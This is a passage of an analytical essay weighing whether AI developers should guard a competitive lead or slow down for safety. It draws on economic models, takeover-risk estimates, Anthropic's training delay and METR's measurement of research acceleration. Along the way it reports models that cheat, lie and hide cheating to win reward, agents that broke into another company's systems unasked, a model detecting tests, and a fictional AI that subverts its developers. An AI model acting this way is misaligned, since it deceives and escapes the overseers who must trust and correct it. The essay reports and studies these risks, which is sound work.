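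OpenAI can apply this clause without estimating its lead, because a rival's release is public. But the clause doesn't require the rival to be close, so a developer two years ahead could invoke it after a much weaker competitor acted carelessly. The case for guarding a lead doesn't support relaxing safeguards in that situation. The clause may not last, since OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

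### When an early lead lasts

Whether being overtaken is permanent depends partly on economics. Sytsma uses his RAND model to examine when an early lead would last even if nobody used force. He calls such a lead a decisive economic advantage. The leader's gains produce further gains, and the follower has no realistic way to restore the balance in time to matter. The term describes the leader's ability to dominate, whether or not it wants to.

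A bloc with better AI deploys it more widely, because better systems are worth using in more places. Wide use gives developers data and experience for improving the systems. It also raises the bloc's income, which pays for more chips and data centres, and these allow still wider use. Meanwhile, the gaps between the leader and the follower tend to close because knowledge spreads to the follower and the leader runs out of new places to use AI.

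In the simplest case, chips are plentiful and investment adjusts quickly. Once the leader's initial head start has faded, two equations describe what happens to the gaps, which Sytsma measures on a logarithmic scale:

Rate of change of technology gap = β × deployment gap − a × technology gap

Rate of change of deployment gap = ρ × technology gap − b × deployment gap

β is how much the leader learns from wider deployment, and ρ is how much better technology widens deployment. The rates at which the gaps would close by themselves are a and b. (Sytsma writes these as negative numbers.) If a and b are positive, the lead grows when

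βρ > ab

Sytsma notes that a closing rate of 0.14 a year would halve a technology gap in about five years. If both gaps start out equal and have that closing rate, they shrink by about 4 percent a year when β and ρ are both 0.10 (an invented value) and grow by about 6 percent a year when both are 0.20.

When the gaps are growing, even a tiny lead will widen, so a leader that lets a rival pass it, however narrowly, will fall further behind. When the gaps are shrinking, the rival's lead will fade and the loss is temporary. A leader therefore has to know both how far ahead it is and whether the gaps are growing or shrinking, and it may be just as unsure about the second.

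How fast the gap grows also matters. A gap growing at 6 percent a year takes about 12 years to double, so a country slightly behind would have years to respond. Sytsma finds that a follower can delay or prevent an advantage that builds up through deployment and investment. A few months could settle the outcome only if the feedback were much stronger, or if better AI sped up AI research so much that the technology gap widened without any help from deployment. In the second case, *a* would be negative in the equations. Sytsma concludes that this kind of intelligence explosion is sufficient but not necessary for a decisive economic advantage.

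A chip shortage can slow the leader at first, because it can't use its better systems everywhere. But the shortage can later keep the follower from catching up, because the leader's higher income lets it buy more chips. Suppose the technology gap and the chip gap would each close at 0.14 a year, the feedback β is 0.10, and the income gap adds to the chip gap at a rate of 0.10. By Sytsma's equations for this case, the lead eventually grows by about 2 percent a year, even though the same feedback was too weak to sustain it when chips were plentiful.

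These results depend on the simplifying assumptions that AI can fully replace human workers and that the forces closing the gaps don't strengthen as the gaps widen. Sytsma notes that if catching up gets easier the further behind a follower is, a growing lead would eventually level off, though possibly at a very large size.

### From better models to power

A country with much better AI than its rival would still face the rival's nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers keep second-strike forces, such as submarines at sea and missiles on mobile launchers, so they can retaliate after a surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues describe a fear that superintelligent AI could find and destroy these forces, or build a missile defence that nothing gets through. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who replies that countermeasures could defeat such attempts in ways that even superintelligence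 would struggle to overcome.

A disarming attack has to work almost perfectly. If the attacker has an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 200 weapons, it has only a 13 percent chance of destroying all of them. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, it would need a 99.95 percent chance against each one. The attacker would also have to trust that figure without a full test, because a realistic trial against the enemy's whole force would start the war. It can practise on its own submarines and run simulations, but a simulation leaves out whatever the attacker doesn't know, such as an extra submarine or a secret procedure for launching without orders.

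An attack on the enemy's command system might disable many weapons at once, so the attempts to disable each one would not be independent. That would improve the odds of disabling them all, but the attacker would be risking its own cities on a single untried plan.

New technology also takes time to deploy. Rendall and colleagues cite sceptics who point out that even brilliant ideas have to go through procurement and production before they make a difference. Anthropic disagrees about some military uses, and thinks a government could take only weeks to field a new ability to find software vulnerabilities or coordinate drone swarms. Both claims can be true, because a cyberattack doesn't require the many factories that a missile defence does.

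A follower can also make up for weaker AI by using it more. In Sytsma's model, output depends on the quality of the technology multiplied by the amount of work that people and AI systems do with it. If the leader's technology is twice as good but the follower gets twice as much work done per person, the two have the same income per person, given equal capital.

Some of a rival's strengths lie outside AI. Anthropic acknowledges that China has abundant, cheap energy. According to NDTV Profit, Victor Gao, vice-president of the Centre for China and Globalisation, told a conference in Malaysia that China's control of rare earths would help it block American dominance in AI. Gao was making a political threat and had strong reason to exaggerate, but a country that leads in AI can't ignore the threat if it buys essential materials from its rival.

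If these obstacles hold, a country that loses its lead in AI still has its nuclear deterrent, most of its economy and time to catch up. Its mistake is serious but recoverable, so it could reasonably have risked more of its lead on safety.

Guarding a lead can also be dangerous. Rendall and colleagues think China or the United States might risk nuclear war to prevent the other from gaining a decisive strategic advantage, especially if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. They find it hard to imagine either going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing apparently harmless AI research. By their reasoning, even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quicker to attack in a crisis. A country that extends its lead to avoid being overtaken may therefore make an attack more likely.

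### If growth is fast enough

Advocates of guarding the lead can reply that anyone who cites all these obstacles is assuming something like today's pace of technology. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought, who think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade seems likely if AI companies keep scaling up without an agreement to slow down. At that pace, a leader one year ahead would be ten years ahead by ordinary standards. It might have sensors and interceptors that its rival had not begun to design. Rendall and colleagues add that people may be unable to judge what a superintelligent system could do to a nuclear deterrent, much as gorillas could not work out how humans might defeat them.

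This reply assumes that the leader keeps its one-year lead, which requires the leader to produce most of the progress itself and keep that progress secret. Rendall and colleagues note that some analysts expect espionage to make any advantage short-lived.

The speed-up has to reach factories and shipyards as well as software. Suppose a new defence system normally takes five years to design and three to build. If AI makes design ten times as fast but building still takes three years, the project takes three and a half years instead of eight. A one-year lead is then worth about 2.3 years of ordinary progress rather than ten. During the three years of building, the rival may notice what the leader is making and respond by hiding its own weapons better, producing more of them or attacking first.

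Even if growth is fast enough, the leader has to decide whether to rely on an attack it can't test. If people can judge what superintelligence can do no better than gorillas can judge what humans can do, the same is true of the leader's generals. They would have to trust the system's own estimate of whether the attack would succeed. The reply therefore assumes an AI that can defeat a nuclear power and still does what its owners want. Rendall and colleagues think the real question is whether humans would remain in control of such a system at all. A leader that built it first by skipping safety work would have less reason to trust it.

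## The case that rushing is the costlier error

People who fear rushing more than falling behind argue that falling behind is easier to recover from. A country or company that falls behind still has its staff, chips and older models, and it can bargain, copy or try to catch up. A developer that rushes can withdraw or repair a release only while it still controls the system. If a leader loses control of a system more capable than the people running it, neither the leader nor its rivals may be able to fix the mistake.

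Fast growth makit harder to stay in control, because developers have less time to find and fix a fault before it becomes dangerous. Suppose a developer finds that its training method produces systems that cheat, and needs nine months to fix the method. At the current pace, the first system capable of irreversible harm is two years away, so the developer has 15 months to spare. If research becomes four times as fast, that system arrives in six months, three months before the fix. A leader nine months ahead could stop and finish the fix, but it will probably carry on if it wrongly believes it is only three months ahead.

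The fix comes too late only if AI speeds up safety work much less than the rest of AI research. One reason to expect this is that people would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, and might not know whether to trust the checkers.

### Christiano's lectures

Paul Christiano, who argued in 2018 that takeoff would be slow, made the case for slowing down in the Hinton Lectures, three public talks he gave in Toronto in November 2026. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but was speaking for himself. He began by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

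He expects faster progress because AI is starting to automate AI research. According to BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026), he told his audience that AI had produced more advances in mathematics in October than people had made in the previous decade, and asked what would happen if machine learning went the same way. He thinks the two fields are similar. Machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but AI companies are putting far more money into automating it. The need for computing power could still matter a great deal, because researchers have to test new training methods on expensive chips, whereas a mathematician can check a proof without a data centre.

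Christiano also cited a recent finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. He was speaking in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, summarised and quoted by the blogger Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. Christiano said he was generally happy with his old predictions, except that AI had moved "way faster than I anticipated".

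A faster pace would be less worrying if developers could reliably control what they build. Christiano argues that current training produces models that pursue high scores, and that some cheat and lie to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to hide it better. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during a test, though no one had asked them to. Christiano and Amodei both treat the incident as a small version of what they fear.

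Christiano puts the chance of a takeover at about even if developers build AI as quickly and easily as they can. He hopes the risk is much lower, because he doesn't expect them to go quite that fast. In the interview he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slows down, and the risk of losing control in that year nearer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He says such numbers aren't based on a quantitative model or a set of similar past events, so they are one well-placed expert's opinion.

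### Which mistake costs more

Which error is worse depends heavily on the size of the takeover risk. Suppose six months of safety work would halve the risk, and any developer that skips this work runs the full risk. One leader is six months ahead but thinks it is barely ahead, so it rushes. Another is barely ahead but thinks it is six months ahead, so it pauses for six months while a rival rushes past it.

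| Takeover risk if the winner rushes | What the needless rush adds | What the overlong pause adds | Rushing is the costlier error if a rival's victory is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2 points of takeover risk | 96-point chance that a rival wins and keeps control of its AI | less than 1/48 as bad as a takeover |
| 20% | 10 points | 80-point chance | less than 1/8 as bad |
| 50% | 25 points | 50-point chance | less than half as bad |

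Someone who puts the risk at about 50 percent, as Christiano does, could consider a Chinese victory a third as bad as an AI takeover and still fear rushing more than losing the race. Someone who puts the risk at 4 percent would fear rushing more only if they considered a rival's victory almost harmless. As the risk rises, a rival also becomes less likely to benefit from winning, since it may lose control of its own system if it rushes.

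These results depend just as much on how far the six months of work would reduce the risk. If the work cut the risk from 50 percent to 45 percent, rushing would be the worse error only for someone who thought a rival's victory was less than a tenth as bad as a takeover.

### Why slow down now

A leader might accept all this and still want to save its pause for later, when its systems are more dangerous and it knows more about them. Christiano would slow down now because he doubts that developers could stop safely during an intelligence explosion. They might not notice that things were going wrong, and their security is too weak to keep a powerful model from being stolen while they hold it back.

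Theft could wipe out a lead overnight. If a developer that is six months ahead stops to examine a dangerous model and a rival steals a copy, the two are level and, as Zvi points out, the developer is then racing someone even less able to handle the model safely. Kokotajlo told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that security experts inside and outside the AI companies think it is very hard to stop determined Chinese espionage. He said the companies weren't trying very hard, because many of the necessary precautions would slow them down.

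Christiano therefore wants developers and governments to use the time to build the security, oversight and risk management they would need to slow down later. A month spent on security now shortens the lead by up to a month, but it also protects the rest of the lead from being lost through theft. The argument is weaker for other safety work. If developers can learn much more from next year's models than from this year's, a month spent studying this year's could be less useful than a month saved for later.

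Amodei makes a similar argument in his September essay to explain why he had not supported a pause earlier. He writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying because they can do what the 2023 models couldn't.

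### What Amodei would do with the time

Amodei says he changed his mind because progress has been faster since the summer and because of OpenAI's incident in July. He worries that within six to 12 months, a group of agents no worse behaved than OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

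An Anthropic co-founder hopes for an extra year or two, which he would use to run AI companies more carefully, improve alignment, test models for longer, and advance interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. He proposes that outside evaluators work inside each company, companies in democracies agree on limits, and governments seek some coordination with China.

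Amodei also warns, in a passage quoted in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, that if democracies slow down by more than their lead over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, Chinese projects "will pull ahead". He therefore wants to make that lead as large as possible through export controls and other measures.

By his own figures, American companies have little room to slow down, because their lead over China is rarely longer than the six to 12 months that may remain before a dangerous swarm is possible. Stopping completely for six months would extend that time to 12 to 18 months, but might leave them with no lead. To gain the year or two he wants, they would need a longer lead, an agreement with China, or for Chinese companies to slow down too.

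The rule also makes the time available for safety depend directly on an estimate of the lead. If American officials think the country is six months ahead when it is really 12, they will rule out six months of safety work that it has time for. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at GovAI, suspects that they are likely to err in this direction. She asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough to slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes from their policies that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better". Officials who believe that will never think they have months to spare, even if their estimate is accurate.

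### Six weeks

Anthropic is giving up a small part of its lead by delaying pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a model, by six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no particular incident prompted the decision, and that Amodei will extend the delay if he isn't satisfied with progress by January. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* says the company has moved more than 100 additional employees to alignment, security and related work. Part of the security work is making the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, harder to steal.

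A six-week delay would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over another American company, and about 23 percent of a six-month lead over China or 12 percent of a 12-month one. Amodei says the leads are rarely longer than these, so the real shares could be higher. The delay would be a substantial sacrifice for one company, but it would provide at most an eighth of the extra year that Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

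Anthropic will probably lose less than six weeks. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that smaller-scale research is continuing, and that Amodei acknowledges this will make up for some of the delay.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic now also waits 14 days before using it in research on future models, though it can use the model for safety work immediately, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* quotes him comparing the wait to the control rod that keeps a nuclear reaction from running away.

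A fixed wait has little effect while new models take months to build, but a large effect if the process speeds up. If one generation takes 16 weeks, a 14-day wait makes it 12.5 percent longer. If AI systems shorten the process to two weeks, the same wait doubles it, and a 60-day wait makes it more than five times as long.

However fast the rest of the work becomes, a chain of models in which each one helps build the next could have at most 26 generations a year with a 14-day wait. With 60 days it could have six, and with 90 days four. The wait would thus impose by law the kind of minimum generation time that Ord thinks would prevent a singularity. (The limit is looser in practice, because a company could keep using its older models for research while the new one waited.)

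Another advantage of a fixed wait is that nobody needs to estimate a lead to apply it. If every American company has to wait 60 days, a company that thinks it is only a month ahead has no reason to skip the study period for fear of its American rivals.

Waiting 60 to 90 days with each of three generations could still delay American companies by six to nine months in all, which is most or all of their lead over China by Amodei's figures. That would conflict with his own rule unless Chinese companies also slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that they would slow down somewhat, because they gain so much from following American companies closely. It concludes that limits on American companies would use up some of the lead but probably not all of it.

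Enforcement is a harder problem. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* points out that satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering questions about recipes. Evaluators inside an American company could check whether a new model was doing research before its waiting period ended, if they had the access Amodei proposes. They would need China's agreement to do the same at a Chinese company.

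### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025 with Kokotajlo as lead author, dramatizes the same choice. OpenBrain, a fictional American company, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's researchers find inconclusive evidence that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using the system.

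In one ending, the committee fears losing to China and carries on with quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4's goals instead of the company's. People come to trust the successor and give it more and more power, and it eventually kills them. In the other, the committee slows down, shuts Agent-4 off and goes back to an older, safer system. OpenBrain then builds new models whose reasoning people can follow. Humanity survives, although a small group ends up with enormous power.

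In the second ending, OpenBrain stays ahead while it rebuilds partly because it has a two-month lead and partly because the US government gives it the computing power of other American AI companies. If OpenBrain were eight months ahead, the committee could stop with much less fear of China, but if it were only two weeks ahead, even the extra computing power might not be enough to keep it in front.

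The endings are invented, so they are not evidence that racing leads to extinction or that slowing down leads to safety. But they show how a committee could decide to race even if everyone on it cared about the danger, as long as its members were surer about the rival than about the fault.

### When only one company slows

A company that slows down can't make its rivals do the same. Rodriguez (2026) argues in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that each week a company holds back gives its rivals a chance to release a better model and win over its customers, investors and researchers. Freedom Bunker notes that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and that Google says the last ranks first on an index of coding agents.

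The date on which somebody first builds a dangerous system depends on the fastest developer. If the front-runner is three months ahead and delays for six weeks, that date comes six weeks later. If it is two weeks ahead, the same delay postpones the date by only two weeks, because another company then takes the lead. A delay by a company that is already behind doesn't change the date. Anthropic's delay may therefore have postponed the date by six weeks, or not at all.

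Slowing down could make Anthropic's next model safer. Suppose, using invented figures, that four companies each have an independent 10 percent chance of losing control of a system, and that any one failure would be a catastrophe. The total risk is about 34 percent. If one company halves its own risk, the total falls to 31 percent. If all four do so, it falls to 19 percent. One company's effort helps, but most of the benefit comes from getting the others to join in.

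Amodei hopes other AI companies will follow a good example, which he calls a "race to the top". In his November essay, he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies soon become much more interested in those practices. He thinks this works best when Anthropic is in the lead, so every month of that lead it gives up could weaken its influence.

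After his September essay, OpenAI matched Anthropic's commitment to let evaluators work inside the company, a much smaller sacrifice than a delay. A few hours after the November essay, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News. Making such a proposal does not reduce OpenAI's lead.

WPXI reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, but this rise is hard to reconcile with the idea that any company that holds back will immediately lose its investors.

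A delay also does little good if the company ignores what it learns. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and test its Astra model. It then released Astra even though, according to Rodriguez, the testers had found that the model detected about half the time that it was being tested, and had told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether it was safe.

Geoffrey Irving, who has been chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, thinks a slowdown would need the agreement of fewer than ten people, mostly company chief executives and national leaders. But he told interviewer Tom Reed that none of the chief executives wants to act alone. Sacks replies to the chief executives that any company wanting to slow down can do so, and he suspects that those asking for government help want protection from competition. Amodei answers, according to Hindustan Times'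 *Making AI safer is not impossible*, that companies need at least a waiver from competition law, because a court could otherwise treat an agreement to slow down as collusion.

Both can be right, since Anthropic didn't need a waiver to delay its own model but might need one to agree on a delay with OpenAI. Even with a waiver, companies could refuse to join, which is why Amodei wants the rules to become law.

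### Those who want a ban

Other critics think a delay of months is far too short. In the interview *Nate Soares on Why AI Could Kill Us All*, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues to Mounk that if anyone builds an AI better than the best humans at every mental task, the most likely result is that everyone dies. Developers don't write such systems line by line, so they can't find and correct a faulty line as they would in ordinary software.

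If Soares is right, the size of the lead hardly matters. Suppose rushing carries a 95 percent risk of catastrophe, and using the whole lead for safety work reduces it to 90 percent. A leader that judges its lead perfectly would still probably destroy itself and everyone else, and so would a rival that overtook it. Only an agreement that stops everyone would help much.

Amodei rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable for three reasons: authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. In his commentary on the November essay, Zvi replies that the first reason applies only if China keeps going, and asks whether Amodei would want a pause that included everyone. He also finds no explanation of why Amodei thinks safe development is possible, or of how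 Anthropic would find out that it wasn't. The second omission matters more if Christiano is right that companies are not yet good enough at assessing risk to notice when they are losing control.

Rodriguez points out that under a ban on building more powerful systems, people could keep using today's models, businesses could find new uses for them, and researchers could keep studying them. So Amodei's objection to a pause in 2023, that there was nothing worth studying, would be much weaker against a ban now.

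Kokotajlo wants something between Amodei's pacing and a permanent ban. His Plan A is a slowdown agreed between the United States and China, which he discusses with Rodriguez (2026) in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Even under this plan, he expects only 8 percent of Americans to have paid work by the mid-2030s.

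## Whether AI progress is compounding fast enough for this to matter

People who want to guard a lead and people who want to slow down mostly agree that AI progress is very fast and will probably get faster. Others doubt this because they think AI research is getting harder and more expensive about as quickly as AI is getting better at it. If they are right, capability will grow too slowly, or at too high a price, for a company a few months ahead to become dominant. A leader that misjudges its lead by three months will then have made an ordinary business mistake that it has time to recover from.

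The sceptics could be wrong about today's pace and still be right that it won't keep rising. A better tool can speed a company up once without starting a process that keeps speeding itself up.

### When acceleration sustains itself

Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI, using a fixed stock of chips. When they become twice as good at research, they do twice as much of it each month. But they have used up some of the easier ideas, so the next doubling takes h times as much research as the last one. Each doubling therefore takes h/2 times as long as the one before.

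| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the last (h) | Months taken by the first four doublings | Returns parameter (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 | 1.7 |
| 2 times | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 1 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27, 40.5 | 0.63 |

The returns parameter, R, is the number of times research ability doubles, in the long run, each time the total amount of research doubles, and here it equals log 2 / log h. If R is above 1, AI gets better at finding ideas faster than ideas get harder to find, so progress keeps accelerating without outside help. If R is below 1, progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the last unless someone adds more chips, people or money.

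In the growth equation dC/dt = kC^r, the exponent r equals 2 − 1/R. The squared version, in which capability reaches infinity on a fixed date, is therefore the extreme case where ideas never get harder to find.

AI can speed up research a great deal without meeting this condition. If an assistant doubles the pace of a company's researchers, the company progresses twice as fast. But if R is below 1, the extra progress won't improve the assistant enough to keep the pace rising, and the company will gradually slow down again as research gets harder.

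### Limited chips and limited data

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* reports that most of AI companies' R&D computing power goes to internal research and producing data rather than final training runs.

Suppose research output depends equally on the ability of the AI researchers and on the chips available for experiments. Doubling ability alone would then raise output by a factor of about 1.41, the square root of 2. In the first row of the table, each doubling would take 1.06 times as long as the last instead of 0.75 times as long, so progress would slow slightly instead of accelerating. With chips fixed, progress would keep accelerating only if R were above 2.

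Dwarkesh Patel, whom Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith's blog, quotes at length, estimates that each automated researcher would do roughly 50 times as much work in a week as a human one. By the same square-root rule, replacing every human with one such researcher would make output about seven times as large, not 50. A company could restore the acceleration by doubling its chips during each doubling of ability, but it would have to do so in 12 months, then nine, then less than seven. (Better algorithms can also make experiments cheaper, which would relax the limit somewhat.)

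Data could also slow AI progress, because some of it takes a fixed amount of time to collect. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, told Transformer that AI systems would need real-world experience to learn many of the skills involved in AI research, and that nobody has recorded much of it. He thinks that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, developers would first need months of recordings, and the first attempt to learn from them would fail. He expects such delays to stretch the takeoff by several years.

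Tom Davidson of Forethought thinks AI could get past this problem quickly by learning to use data more efficiently. A teenager needs only about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive, which shows that greater efficiency is possible. He also points out that AI can produce its own training material in fields where it can check the answers, such as coding and mathematics.

Progress might still be very fast even with a firm limit on data. If each doubling of capability needed two months of new recordings, however clever the AI systems became, capability could still double every two months, and a three-month error in judging a lead would still correspond to a 2.8-fold difference in capability. The sceptics' argument therefore depends on the delays being as long as Reed expects.

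### What METR found at Anthropic

The most detailed evidence about the pace of AI progress inside a leading company comes from the evaluation group METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent 11 weeks inside the company with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time researchers and interviewed employees about 15 times. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

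Anthropic also let METR see benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute, records of algorithmic progress, and internal surveys. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to a passage Zvi quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, such as a coding problem with a clear test of success.

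The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. METR fitted one trend to Anthropic's models before October 2025 and another to those since. The later trend is 1.9 times as steep, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including models from all developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later acceleration look larger than it was, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

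METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI now accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration, though it thinks other causes probably played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

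80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that the acceleration began at about the time Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started it, but METR doesn't think any of them explains why it has lasted. The timing makes AI a plausible cause but doesn't rule out other changes from the same months.

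Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, those using the company's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers these answers very weak evidence, partly because employees put little effort into them.

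Earlier figures of this kind also needed discounting. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said that the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubted that Anthropic's AI was as useful as making every employee four times faster at everything, including meetings.

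A company can honestly report that AI makes some of its work 12 times as fast, even if the company as a whole is moving only twice as fast. If AI speeds up 55 percent of the work by that much and doesn't affect the rest, the whole job takes about half as long. Speeding up that 55 percent further would hardly help, because the other 45 percent already takes up most of the time. Progress would get much faster only if AI took over more of the remaining work.

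AI progress had only just begun to compound by October. METR reports that AI couldn't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model, though researchers described "signs of life". METR saw no shortage of ideas, chips or data that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more.

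The study is therefore good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, but weaker evidence that R is above 1, because a good assistant could produce a lasting doubling of speed on its own. A rise from twice the old pace to four times over the next year, without a matching increase in chips or staff, would be much harder to explain without a self-sustaining process. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have recently risen further, according to uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

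### What outsiders can't check

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Readers can see why the test scores suggest a doubling, but they can't see most of what persuaded METR, and they can't estimate R for themselves.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that publishing what drives the acceleration would be commercially harmful and might help others go faster. The second reason makes sense for a company worried about a race, but it also means that companies may be least willing to publish the strongest evidence of a fast takeoff.

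METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. METR also disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to a member of METR's team, who declined, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

Ord estimates a smaller acceleration from the published scores, about 1.4 times rather than 1.9, because he allows for a one-off jump in ability. 80,000 Hours explains that Anthropic's Mythos model came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. To lower the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, the jump would have to equal roughly half a year of progress at the old pace. With only a year of data since October 2025, a single jump of that size could skew the whole trend.

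Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores aren't the main reason METR reached its conclusion; they are only the part that Anthropic didn't redact. This is fair to METR, but it can't persuade anyone who doesn't already trust METR's judgment. Karthik Tadepalli, who built the simulations of research returns, tried to check the result against public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced.

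Anthropic's statements have moved in the same direction. The company had set a warning threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that its models had not reached that point. METR said in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that it was plausible the company's July models already had. 80,000 Hours reports that METR's analysis of Anthropic's private figures gave a speedup of 1.97. The difference between that and the threshold of 2 is tiny compared with METR's uncertainty. 80,000 Hours also reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock-market filing that it has crossed the threshold.

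### The sceptics' evidence

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, argued in a September post published by Noahpinion that an intelligence explosion was not imminent. According to Noahpinion's summary, he said OpenAI's results on research tasks showed that AI could automate only short pieces of the research process. He also said returns to research were diminishing, so each increase in AI ability would produce a smaller increase in speed. Keeping up the pace would take exponentially more chips and money, he argued, and there was no sign yet that progress was accelerating.

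METR's report, published two months later, is strong evidence against the last of these claims, at least for Anthropic. But it doesn't refute Naam's reading of OpenAI's results. A model that can do only short pieces of research can still double how fast the people directing it work, which is roughly what Anthropic's staff described. His claim is a stronger argument against a full takeoff, where AI has to do the long pieces too, including choosing which questions to pursue.

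The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accept that AI progress has accelerated, but they find that each unit of progress has required more research spending than the last. They also estimate an economic model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find, which makes an intelligence explosion less likely.

How much less likely a self-sustaining acceleration becomes depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find. They get harder in all three rows of the table, including the one in which progress keeps accelerating. Ruling out a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed chips and fully automated research requires showing that each doubling of ability takes more than twice as much research as the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find lowers the estimate of R, but may still leave it above 1.

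The rising cost of each step matters even if R is high, because a company has to pay for its chips before it earns anything from the model they train. If every step costs twice as much as the last, the tenth costs 512 times as much as the first. A leader might reach the limit of what it can afford well before AI could do all its own research. But its rivals would face the same bills, and a poorer rival could find it harder to take advantage of the leader's mistaken pause.

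In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues took a position between METR's warning and the sceptics' confidence, finding that the feedback from AI into AI research was strengthening but not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. This is compatible with METR's findings of a large contribution from AI assistance and only early signs of autonomous research.

Smith, who writes Noahpinion, thinks the argument over an intelligence explosion may matter less than both sides suppose. He points out that in about three years AI went from failing at simple addition to solving problems that had defeated every mathematician, and nobody counts that as an intelligence explosion. Steady progress can still be fast enough to make a lead of a few months valuable.

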